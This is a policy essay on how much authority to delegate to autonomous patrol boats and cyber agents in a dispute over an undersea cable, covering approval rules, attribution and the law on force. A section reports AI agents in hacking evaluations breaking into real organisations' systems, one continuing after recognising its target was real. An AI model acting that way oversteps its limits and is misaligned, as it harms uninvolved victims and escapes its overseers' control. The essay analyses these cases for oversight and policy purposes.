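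Seizing a boat is seldom urgent enough to delegate to a machine, because hooking and towing it takes minutes, which leaves time to ask a person. A state can return what it seized, as China did with an American underwater drone in 2016, but an uncrewed boat that grapples a trawler by mistake has detained the trawler's crew. Government ships on non-commercial service are generally immune from seizure by other states, but lawyers disagree about the status of an uncrewed naval boat because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew.

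Damage often can't be undone. The best reason to let a machine cause it without asking is defence against something that arrives faster than a person can react, such as a missile aimed at a crewed ship. That reason mostly disappears if there are no people to protect. The law of self-defence also requires force to be necessary and proportionate. This depends partly on the rival's intent, which a boat's sensors can't measure.

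Speed also matters for counter-intrusion, because an intruder may abandon a computer before anyone approves breaking into it. Software can pursue more intruders than any staff could, too. But the computer may belong to a third party, the effects may spread, and the rival can't easily tell a counter-intrusion from preparation for war. Sending a boat into the rival's waters brings fewer technical surprises, but it openly violates the rival's sovereignty.

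### When asking is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows why network defence and counter-intrusion call for different rules, even though the same program may do both. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss from waiting for a person when the attack is real, and H the harm of acting on a false alarm. Let r be the chance that the person catches a false alarm. Asking is worthwhile if:

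(1 − p)rH > pL

Usually, only a small share of alarms are real. Suppose one check in 10,000 coincides with a real attack, and the defence catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. Then only about 9% of its alarms are real.

The other figures here are invented, but their relative sizes are plausible. Suppose that waiting for an officer's answer lets an intruder do 100 units of harm, and that cutting off a healthy computer does 1. Asking then adds an average of 9 units of harm per alarm. An officer who catches 90% of the mistakes prevents only 0.8 units, so the program should act alone. For breaking into State B's server, suppose that waiting does 5 units of harm and a mistake does 500. Asking then adds 0.45 units per alarm and prevents about 228, even if the officer catches only half the mistakes.

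If the officer approves everything, r is zero and asking saves nothing. The owner can then forbid the action instead of letting the machine act alone. Even if breaking into a real attacker's server were worth 100 units, the average gain per alarm would be 9, against an average harm of 455.

### Supervision in name only

Short reaction times can bring r close to zero. Leys's example is the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles in the last seconds of their flight. Waiting for a crew member's approval might mean losing the ship, so the crew can set the gun to find and shoot targets automatically. Leys argues that once the exchange is too fast for human reactions, a person on the loop is at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous. People still decide when to switch the automatic mode on, perhaps hours before anything happens.

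Extra time doesn't always help. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

A British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification transponder apparently wasn't working, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Leys notes that the operators had been trained to trust the software when threats seemed to require superhuman reactions. The crew had time for a check but little to check against, because the system that recommended firing was also their main source of evidence. Stanislav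 Petrov, who doubted the Soviet missile warning in 1983, could call radar stations that didn't depend on the warning system.

The Patriot cases suggest that an approval step is worth little without a second source of information. They come from open war and involve an older, partly automated system, but they are still good evidence about supervision.

Too many requests can have the same effect as too little time. If each of State A's four boats sends a request every five minutes, the duty officer has to answer 48 an hour, or one every 75 seconds, not counting requests from the network defence. At that rate, the officer will probably start approving them by habit.

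### Automated self-defence

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that a state using automated self-defence could in effect delegate the start of an armed conflict to a machine. Their examples are autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that provoke each other, and automated responses to cyberattacks.

They also fear that leaders will defer to AI systems because these seem to reason like people. They argue that language models only predict the next symbol and cannot deliberate, a view that looks increasingly hard to defend. But their fear doesn't depend on that view, since the Patriot crews deferred to software that nobody mistook for a person.

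No boat at the cable could start a war alone, because none has a gun and State B's government would still choose its response. The decision delegated to a boat would be smaller than that, but it could leave both governments with a damaged boat, an angry public and few good options. The network defence is more worrying because nobody can predict what a counter-intrusion will reach.

The best-known reported programme of this type is MonsterMind. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US National Security Agency secrets, told Wired in 2014 that the agency was developing software to detect and block foreign cyberattacks automatically, and that it would also be able to counterattack without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so someone in China could make an attack look Russian and the United States might strike a Russian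 hospital in response. He also objected that the software would need to scan nearly all private traffic entering the country.

The NSA never publicly confirmed MonsterMind, and Snowden is the only source for the automatic counter-attack. The case therefore shows that people have contested this kind of delegation, but it provides no evidence of how such a system would behave. Snowden's first objection holds whether or not anyone built the system. Blocking traffic from the wrong computer is a nuisance that the owner can undo, but attacking the wrong computer creates a new victim, possibly in a country that had no part in the dispute.

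### Where the United States draws the line

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and contains guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, although many people think it goes further.

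Its main tool is review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. They must repeat the process if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. It is sensible to apply the same requirement to response rules, since a small software update can cause an exchange to escalate when it would otherwise have died down.

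That review covers little of the ladder. In *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop that the directive leaves out cyber systems because other policies govern them. The directive also exempts autonomous systems from senior review if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers. An unarmed boat that blocks a rival may not count as a weapon system at all. In a low-level conflict, the directive therefore applies mainly to deliberate damage, the action an owner is least likely to delegate.

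US policy now favours more delegation in cyber operations. According to Just Security, the Cyber Strategy for America, which the White House released on 6 March 2026, commits the government to adopting agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks by itself) to "securely scale network defense and disruption". The commitment covers both defence, which can stay inside American networks, and disruption, which usually means acting inside someone else's.

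The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the formal rule. The Pentagon did revise its targeting doctrine in April. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements don't strictly conflict, because the doctrine is describing the future.

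In a September memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo is meant to speed up approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it.

Oversight hasn't kept pace. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts as of February. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the department had also left 29 of 64 planned measures unfinished. When the auditors questioned officials on ten AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for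 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But continuous monitoring is how an owner would learn that a delegated action had started to go wrong.

A Senate committee approved firmer terms in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would make human judgement a legal requirement and ensure that operators can intervene or shut a system down. The military would also have to record how its systems select targets and keep a store of data on failures and near misses. That store might be the most useful part, because there is little evidence on how these systems fail. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and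 it will expire unless it passes before 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) follows its progress).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the US military was already using, fell out over who may set such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Tan found that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, so even a contract that banned them would have left room for dispute.

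The White House sided with the Pentagon in June. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, since it targets a repeated pattern of conduct and allows waivers of up to a year.

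A government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its boats during an encounter. That doesn't answer the argument about reliability, which has to be settled by testing. Jensen and colleagues found that language models answered written questions inconsistently. They didn't test weapon control, but their results support caution about letting such a model choose serious acts.

### What China and Russia have said

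The June memorandum asserts that America's competitors use AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no evidence. Official Chinese and Russian statements are too general to confirm or refute the claim.

At UN talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its narrow definition covers only weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expected. A patrol boat that its owner can recall would fall outside this definition, even if it rammed a rival vessel without being told to.

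Russia opposes a new treaty. It accepts that people should keep control of such weapons but wants each state to decide what control means. Its apparent use of the V2U without a link to an operator suggests that it interprets control loosely, at least in wartime. State A's planners could not learn from either position whether a rival's boat may jam or block without asking, so they would have to infer it from how the boats behave.

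### Safeguards for cyber agents

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argue in Just Security that a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents is unlikely to work because states have such strong reasons to want them. As technical safeguards, they recommend integrity monitoring, which checks whether an agent is still pursuing its assigned goal or whether someone has tampered with it, and a fail-safe that stops the agent if something goes wrong.

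IAPS doesn't trust technical measures alone, because a good cyber agent is built to get round this kind of control, and rival states may try to sabotage it. In the United States, it therefore recommends that high-risk offensive operations require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment, much as covert action already does. IAPS also wants states to commit internationally to keeping some targets off limits.

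Executive approval suits operations that take weeks to prepare. It also requires a named person to put the risks in writing before anyone is under attack. It works much less well for a defence program designed to strike back within a second, because no president or minister can review a decision that quickly. Officials would have to approve the whole class of replies in advance, and their approval could become as nominal as an overloaded officer's. It would be safer to read the proposal as a bar on automatic counter-intrusion, so that the agent doesn't carry out an operation unless someone senior has had time to approve that particular one.

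Approval should also limit what the agent may do afterwards. IAPS warns that an agent may drift from its objective or interact with other agents in unexpected ways. An official who authorises it to copy files from one server hasn't knowingly authorised it to spread to twenty, so the authorisation should list the permitted systems and effects as well as the goal.

### If the rival delegates more

The obvious objection to these limits is that they give a more permissive rival an advantage. If State A's boats need approval to act and State B's don't, State B may win any contest that lasts only seconds. Hegseth argued similarly in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

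The objection has some force for jamming and network attacks, but much less for seizure, which is slow. State A can also recover much of the lost time by letting its systems defend themselves against each hostile act without approval. Its boats could change frequency when jammed and pull free when grappled, and its network defence could restore damaged software. These measures would not give State B's machines an attack to respond to.

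Loose rules can also harm the side that adopts them. The Patriot batteries killed three people on their own side. In a letter about the update to Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that rivals would manipulate hastily fielded American systems into causing an incident, in the hope that allies would then withdraw access to bases or airspace. State B could provoke an incident with State A's boats in the same way if it knew that they rammed anything that came within 20 metres. Steckler adds that carelessly delegating lethal decisions could make soldiers reluctant to adopt autonomous systems at all, and the permissive side would then lose some of the speed it wanted.

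State A is still at some disadvantage, because State B could seize a boat every week while State A's officer is asking for instructions, until State A has no patrol left. State A's government could then reasonably grant its boats one more permission, after testing it. It should do so openly within its own chain of command, because the more likely failure is that a tired officer starts approving every request and nobody notices that the rule has changed.

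### The ladder at the cable

For State A's four boats and its network defence, a cautious first version of the ladder could look like this:

| Action | What the machines may do alone | Who must approve more |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Track and film from at least 200 metres | Duty officer, to go closer |
| Warn | Send a fixed message giving the cable's position | Duty officer, to threaten a response |
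| Manoeuvre | Avoid collisions, back away, pull free of a grapple | Duty officer, to block a rival's path |
| Jam | Nothing, though a jammed boat may change frequency | Duty officer, against one identified boat |
| Block inside State A's own network | Isolate a computer or restore clean software | Duty officer, to disconnect the whole fleet |
| Seize | Nothing | Fleet commander |
| Damage | Nothing | Defence minister |
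| Act inside State B's network or territory | Nothing | Head of government, with a written risk assessment |

State A should enforce the blank permissions in hardware where it can. A grapple that stays locked until it receives a code from shore is safer than a software rule against using it. The network defence shouldn't hold the tools or passwords for breaking into other people's computers. This matters most if the defence is an AI agent, which might otherwise find a reason to use them.

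The table also has to work when the link to shore fails. A machine that loses contact should have less freedom to commit hostile acts. Owners often treat a lost link as a reason to give it more freedom, which is right for navigation. In another of Leys's scenarios, American submersibles have orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. A war then destroys the satellites that connect them to their commanders, and two weeks later one submersible sinks a cruiser during a ceasefire it has no way of knowing about. State A's boats should therefore lose permissions when they lose contact. They could keep filming and avoiding collisions, but an approval to block or jam would lapse, even if the boat was still within the limits of time and place that the officer had set.

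The hardest case is a State B boat that starts to cut the cable while the link is down. Under this table, State A's boats would only film it. That is probably acceptable if State A can send its traffic by another route, because it can repair the cable and will have the recording. If it has no other route, State A might let a boat move slowly into position between the rival and the cable without asking. This would raise the risk of collision, so State A should first test that permission against a rival boat that doesn't stop.

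## Judging an incident: who acted, whether it was meant, how serious it is

One night, one of State A's boats loses its satellite link. Four minutes later, a State B boat runs into it and holes its hull. When the link returns, State A's duty officer has a radar track and some blurred video, and a minister calls to ask whether State B has attacked. Nobody can say yet. The answer depends on who caused the collision and on whose authority, whether it was deliberate, and how serious it is under the law.

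### Five explanations

Attribution means finding out who carried out an act and on whose authority. With a crewed ship, the choice is mostly between a captain who followed orders and one who didn't. An autonomous boat allows more possibilities:

- **Order:** someone in State B told the boat to ram.
- **Overreach:** State B told the boat to keep others away from the cable, and its software chose ramming, which nobody had asked for.
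- **Malfunction:** the rudder jammed or the software froze.
- **Hijacking:** a third party took control of the boat or fed it a false position.
- **Own error:** State A's boat turned across the other's bow, or State A's software took a trawler for a State B boat.

Overreach and malfunction are easy to confuse. When software overreaches, it is working as its designers built it, so the vessel will probably ram again in the same situation, whereas a rudder jam may never recur.

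These differences matter less in the law of state responsibility than one might expect. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their instructions. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues in this body of law. The paper also considers a state's responsibility before deployment, when it develops or buys a system without ensuring that the system complies with the law.

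State B would therefore be responsible for overreach much as it would be for an act it had ordered. It might plead that a malfunction was force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control. But that excuse fails if State B contributed to the fault or had accepted the risk. A navy that sends out uncrewed boats has arguably accepted the risk of a steering failure. If a third party hijacked the boat, the act is the hijacker's, although State B may be at fault for leaving the boat poorly protected.

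State A still needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. A stronger patrol might deter a government that ordered the ramming, but it would not fix a software fault, and more encounters would give the fault more chances to recur.

### What evidence separates them

State A should check for its own errors first, because it already holds the evidence and can examine it within minutes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew made the decision to fire after some of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although data the ship was recording at the time showed it climbing. At the cable, State A can check for a similar error by replaying the damaged boat's log and comparing it with the radar of the other three.

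An order to ram often leaves traces beyond the boat itself. Before a planned ramming, State B might move its other boats clear, bring up a crewed ship or exchange more radio traffic with the shore. A faulty boat is more likely to keep turning after the collision and ignore every call. Overreach should recur in similar conditions, so State A can search its records for encounters at the same distance and speed. If State B's boats turned towards State A's in eleven of twelve such encounters, a fault in one boat is an unlikely explanation. But a standing order could produce the same pattern as overreach, and State A would need State B's instructions and logs to tell which it was.

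False satellite signals usually affect more than one receiver. If nearby fishing boats also reported impossible positions that night, someone may have given State B's boat a false position too.

Investigators have less time to watch a drone than a boat, but a drone that comes down on land leaves a wreck. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, they could read the target list from the drone's unencrypted computer. A damaged boat may sink or go home, and if State A seizes it for examination, it has carried out a seizure of its own.

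Networks produce far more records, but attackers can fake the signs of identity in them. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code imitating North Korean malware, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Governments can also be slow to name a culprit publicly. They blamed Russia for the February 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network about eleven weeks later, though they may have been confident much sooner.

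Nobody has measured how long attribution takes when autonomous systems clash, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Explanation | Evidence at sea or in the air | Evidence in a network | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Other craft moved in support beforehand | Targets and tools match the state's earlier campaigns | Weeks or months |
| Overreach | The same response in similar encounters | Unexpected methods in pursuit of a narrow task | Weeks, or never without the owner's logs |
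| Malfunction | An erratic course and no reply to calls | Repeated actions that achieve nothing | Hours or days |
| Hijacking | False positions on other vessels nearby | Commands from outside the owner's network | Days to months |
| Own error | One sensor contradicts the others | The alarm coincides with a test or update at home | Minutes or hours |

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an intruder entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous agent ran the whole operation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.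 It could then reconstruct what the agent had done, but it still did not know which AI model powered it.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including one it had not released, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, and they broke in to get the solutions to the test. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

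Open Forum's *Running amok* recounts that Hugging Face first suspected a deliberate attack by another AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. The reference to China is doubtful, because the post it quotes from Hugging Face's chief executive mentions only a "frontier lab", which he inferred from the agent's sophistication. He was right about the kind of organisation, but nobody there had meant to attack Hugging Face. A defence ministry that reasoned the same way might have blamed a rival state.

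Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, beginning in April. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. For most of each run, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped. In one of the incidents, the model had not targeted the affected organisation and did not know it existed.

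The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and neither had Australia's government. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, which cites Reuters, reports that an OpenAI agent entered a government health-data portal in June and that the government first heard of it on 10 September. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names but no patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company apologised at the end of September and accepted that it should have told the government sooner.

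Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations by late September, and that Google and Meta had acknowledged incidents too. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, pointed out that Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking. He said nobody knew how widespread autonomous AI hacking was.

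OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to misaligned behaviour, meaning that its models pursued their goal in ways it did not intend. Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to a failure of the test setup. Both companies have an interest in how people understand these events, but in both accounts nobody ordered an attack. By the definitions above, these were cases of overreach, which in Anthropic's runs began with a false belief about where the models were. The victims' logs would still have shown stolen credentials and hours of persistent effort, so skill and persistence are poor evidence that someone gave an order.

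The incidents also show how much attribution can depend on the culprit's honesty. Hugging Face and Australia learned whose agents had entered because OpenAI recognised the activity as its own. A rival military would have less reason to admit responsibility, and a state that had attacked deliberately could now claim that a test agent had escaped. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the act. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under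 way.

State B's unsupported statement that its agent escaped should therefore change State A's judgement very little. Logs from State B would be better evidence, particularly if they match unpublished details in State A's own records.

State B is probably responsible for the agent's acts if the agent belonged to its navy, but not if it belonged to a private company, unless the government instructed or controlled that company. Just Security sets out a view that states arguably also owe a duty of care over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse. On that view, a government could be at fault for careless supervision even if it isn't responsible for the intrusion itself.

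Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial AI models, which refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. State A should choose and test such a model before it needs one, or it may lose the hours that AI analysis was supposed to save.

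### How far to believe an alarm

Most incidents reach the duty officer as an alarm. If real attacks are rare, most of the boats' alarms will be false, as will most of the network defence's. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 is hostile, meaning the other boat jams, blocks or rams. State A's detector catches 95% of hostile encounters and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless ones.

In 10,000 encounters, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one in three of its 293 alarms is correct. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, because only 5 of the other 9,707 encounters are hostile.

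At those odds, an automatic reply makes sense only if answering a real attack gains more than twice what answering a harmless act costs.

A second detector can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both will flag about 90 hostile encounters and only 4 harmless ones, so a double alarm is right 96% of the time. But if half of the first detector's false alarms have a cause, such as heavy rain, that also sets off the second, a double alarm is right only 47% of the time. A camera on a different boat may therefore help more than a second radar on the same one.

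The same alarm is more likely to be right in a crisis, when hostile encounters are more common. If 1 encounter in 10 is hostile, a single alarm is right 84% of the time. But it is hard to know when the rate has changed, and fear can raise the estimate more than the evidence justifies.

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours the commander at the scene warned that "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen" might explain many of the reports. American aircraft still bombed North Vietnam the next day. Historians now generally accept that the second attack never happened, but the reports were easy to believe because the Maddox had been attacked two days earlier.

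Poor record-keeping can have a similar effect more slowly. If State A's analysts log every alarm as a hostile encounter, they will conclude that 2.9% of encounters are hostile, although only 1% are. They will then calculate that 59% of alarms are correct, when the true figure is still 32%.

Even a correct alarm doesn't show who intended the act. If a quarter of the hostile encounters come from overreach, malfunction or hijacking, only about 24% of all alarms are triggered by something State B ordered.

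### The false report about a Chinese ship

A side's own error can also arise after its sensors have collected their data. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act on this claim.

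The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises the rest of their account. A Special Operations Command analyst had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the error.

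The account relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", and War on the Rocks (2026) repeats this without new evidence. A boarding would certainly have caused a serious dispute with China, but we can only guess how China would have responded. The narrower finding, that an AI error passed through the ordinary reporting process and nearly led to a military operation, is better supported.

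Few merchant ships carry parts of nuclear weapons, so the base rate was probably very low. If one in 10,000 did, and the chatbot was as accurate as the detector at the cable, about one positive finding in 200 would be correct. Rewriting the finding as a formal report added no evidence, but it may have made the claim look better supported. State A could reduce this risk by marking every AI-generated judgement and attaching the original data. An officer should have to read that data before approving a hostile act.

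### Force, armed attack and countermeasures

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident" by the operation's scale and effects.

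This leaves some unlawful uses of force that do not entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. The United States disagrees and maintains that any unlawful use of force may justify self-defence. State A and State B could therefore agree on every fact about a sinking and still disagree about whether State A may respond with force.

A state may respond to another state's breach, if it falls below an armed attack, with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Their purpose must be to make the other state comply, not to punish it. They must not involve force, they must be proportionate to the injury, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible. Before taking countermeasures, the victim normally has to demand that the other state stop, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights without doing so.

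A state can also respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats. These require no proof of a breach, so they are useful while attribution is uncertain.

Applied to the cable, the categories look roughly like this:

| State B's act | Probable legal status | Strongest reply likely to be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing at a safe distance | Lawful on the high seas | An unfriendly but lawful act |
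| Copying files from a shore computer | Disputed, since international law has no general ban on spying | An unfriendly but lawful act, unless the intrusion broke another rule |
| Jamming a boat's link | Often a breach, seldom force | A countermeasure |
| Seizing a boat | Probably a breach, possibly force | A countermeasure |
| Sinking a boat | Probably force, perhaps not an armed attack | A countermeasure, or self-defence on the American view |
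| Cutting the cable | Disputed, and dependent on the damage | A countermeasure, or self-defence if the effects resemble those of a military attack |

Both states claim the waters around the cable, so they would dispute even the top row. If the waters belonged to State A, some of State B's patrols might be unlawful even if they touched nothing.

### Adding small acts together

A rival can exploit the gap between force and armed attack by keeping each act small. Some lawyers argue that a series of acts can amount to an armed attack even if none of them would alone. The court has considered this idea several times but has never found a series that qualified.

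In the Nicaragua case, the judges said they had too little information to decide whether certain cross-border incursions amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran challenged the United States' destruction of several of its platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the United States cited a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker, a mine that damaged an American warship and other incidents. The court found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible, and said the incidents before the first American strike did not appear to be an armed attack on the United States "even taken cumulatively". In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the judges again left open whether smaller attacks can together count as an armed attack, because Uganda hadn't shown that Congo was responsible for the attacks on it.

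In *Oil Platforms*, the missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so the court reasoned that nobody could have aimed it at that particular tanker, only programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. This counted against treating the strike as an attack on the United States. State B could make the same argument about an autonomous boat with orders to stop any vessel near the cable.

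International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes the law on the use of force as shifting from intention towards effects, partly because AI systems are opaque and their use makes intention hard to establish. A test based on effects would be easier to apply at the cable. But under that test, a malfunction that sinks three boats could count as more serious than a deliberate ramming that does little damage. *Oil Platforms* suggests that the court has not abandoned intention entirely.

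If State A wants to argue from a series of incidents, it should count only those it has confirmed. A dossier of all 293 alarms from the earlier example would include 198 harmless encounters, and State B could discredit the whole list by disproving a few entries.

### What the loss of an uncrewed vessel counts for

Whether an uncrewed boat can be a warship is disputed. Even if it can't, it may still be immune on the high seas, because other government ships on non-commercial service have the same immunity there as warships. The United States described the underwater drone that China took in 2016 as a sovereign immune vessel.

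The Charter doesn't require deaths, and destroying a state's military property is hard to describe as anything other than force. It is harder to say whether sinking such a boat is also an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the judges did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could justify self-defence, but the mined vessel was a frigate with a large crew. Under the test of scale and effects, the loss of one cheap uncrewed boat would probably fall short of an armed attack. Four boats and the cable together would make a stronger case.

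Even if State A had a right of self-defence, its response would have to be proportionate. The court also considered the large American operation that followed the mining in 1988. The judges found the operation disproportionate, because an unidentified party had damaged one ship without sinking it or killing anyone.

The law is unclear about mistaken self-defence. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for using force if it mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. If the mistake has to be honest and reasonable, a machine's owner would have to show that it tested and deployed the machine carefully. State A's test records could then become evidence in a legal dispute, so State A should keep the unfavourable ones too.

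### Automatic replies on either side of the line

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, examines software that can respond to a network attack without prior human approval. Below the use-of-force threshold, the response is a countermeasure meant to persuade the responsible state to meet its obligations. A response in self-defence must fit the aim of stopping the attack. Both must be proportionate, which is difficult for software that lacks judgement about context and may react arbitrarily to small changes in its input.

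Margulies also worries about excessive caution. A network attack can do wide damage within seconds, so a very strict reading of proportionality would reward whoever struck first. He therefore proposes a "margin of appreciation", a measure of deference to the victim's judgement about its reply. To earn it, the victim must take whatever precautions are feasible:

- map the rival's network in advance
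- rely on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, often including a system that watches the main agent
- help to repair unnecessary damage afterwards, including damage in third countries
- review regularly how the agent performs in the field.

He presents the duty to take these precautions outside armed conflict as an emerging rule, but argues that taking them already counts as evidence of due care. The second check and the regular reviews are sensible whatever their legal status. The duty to repair is also useful, because a state that has to fix the damage has a reason to choose reversible effects.

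Mapping the rival's network is more dangerous. Margulies argues that espionage for this purpose is required where feasible. If both rivals followed this rule, they would constantly be inside each other's networks, and neither could easily tell the other's mapping from preparation for an attack. The precaution might reduce damage to bystanders but cause more alarms.

The margin of appreciation has a similar flaw when both sides claim it. If each may reply 20% more harshly than the act it answers, a court might find every reply reasonable even as the exchange escalated out of control, as the booksellers' prices did. The margin is better suited to excusing an honest misjudgement afterwards than to deciding in advance how harshly a system may respond.

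Attribution is a greater obstacle to automatic countermeasures. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong party does so at its own legal risk. A program that strikes back within a second in effect treats State B as responsible before anyone has considered whether a hijacker or an error on the program's own side caused the incident.

The law has an exception for a state that can't wait. Under the plea of necessity, a state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if the party affected has done nothing wrong. State A might use the plea to justify disabling a foreign computer that was about to shut down its hospitals, but the plea would be very hard to apply to a jammed patrol boat.

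### The collision by stages

Ten minutes after the collision, State A's officer can replay the boat's log. If the log shows a steady course and another boat's radar confirms that State B's boat turned towards State A's, an error by State A's boat is unlikely, but the other explanations remain. The officer can pull the remaining boats back and tell the minister that a State B boat caused the damage for unknown reasons, but does not have enough evidence to call it an attack.

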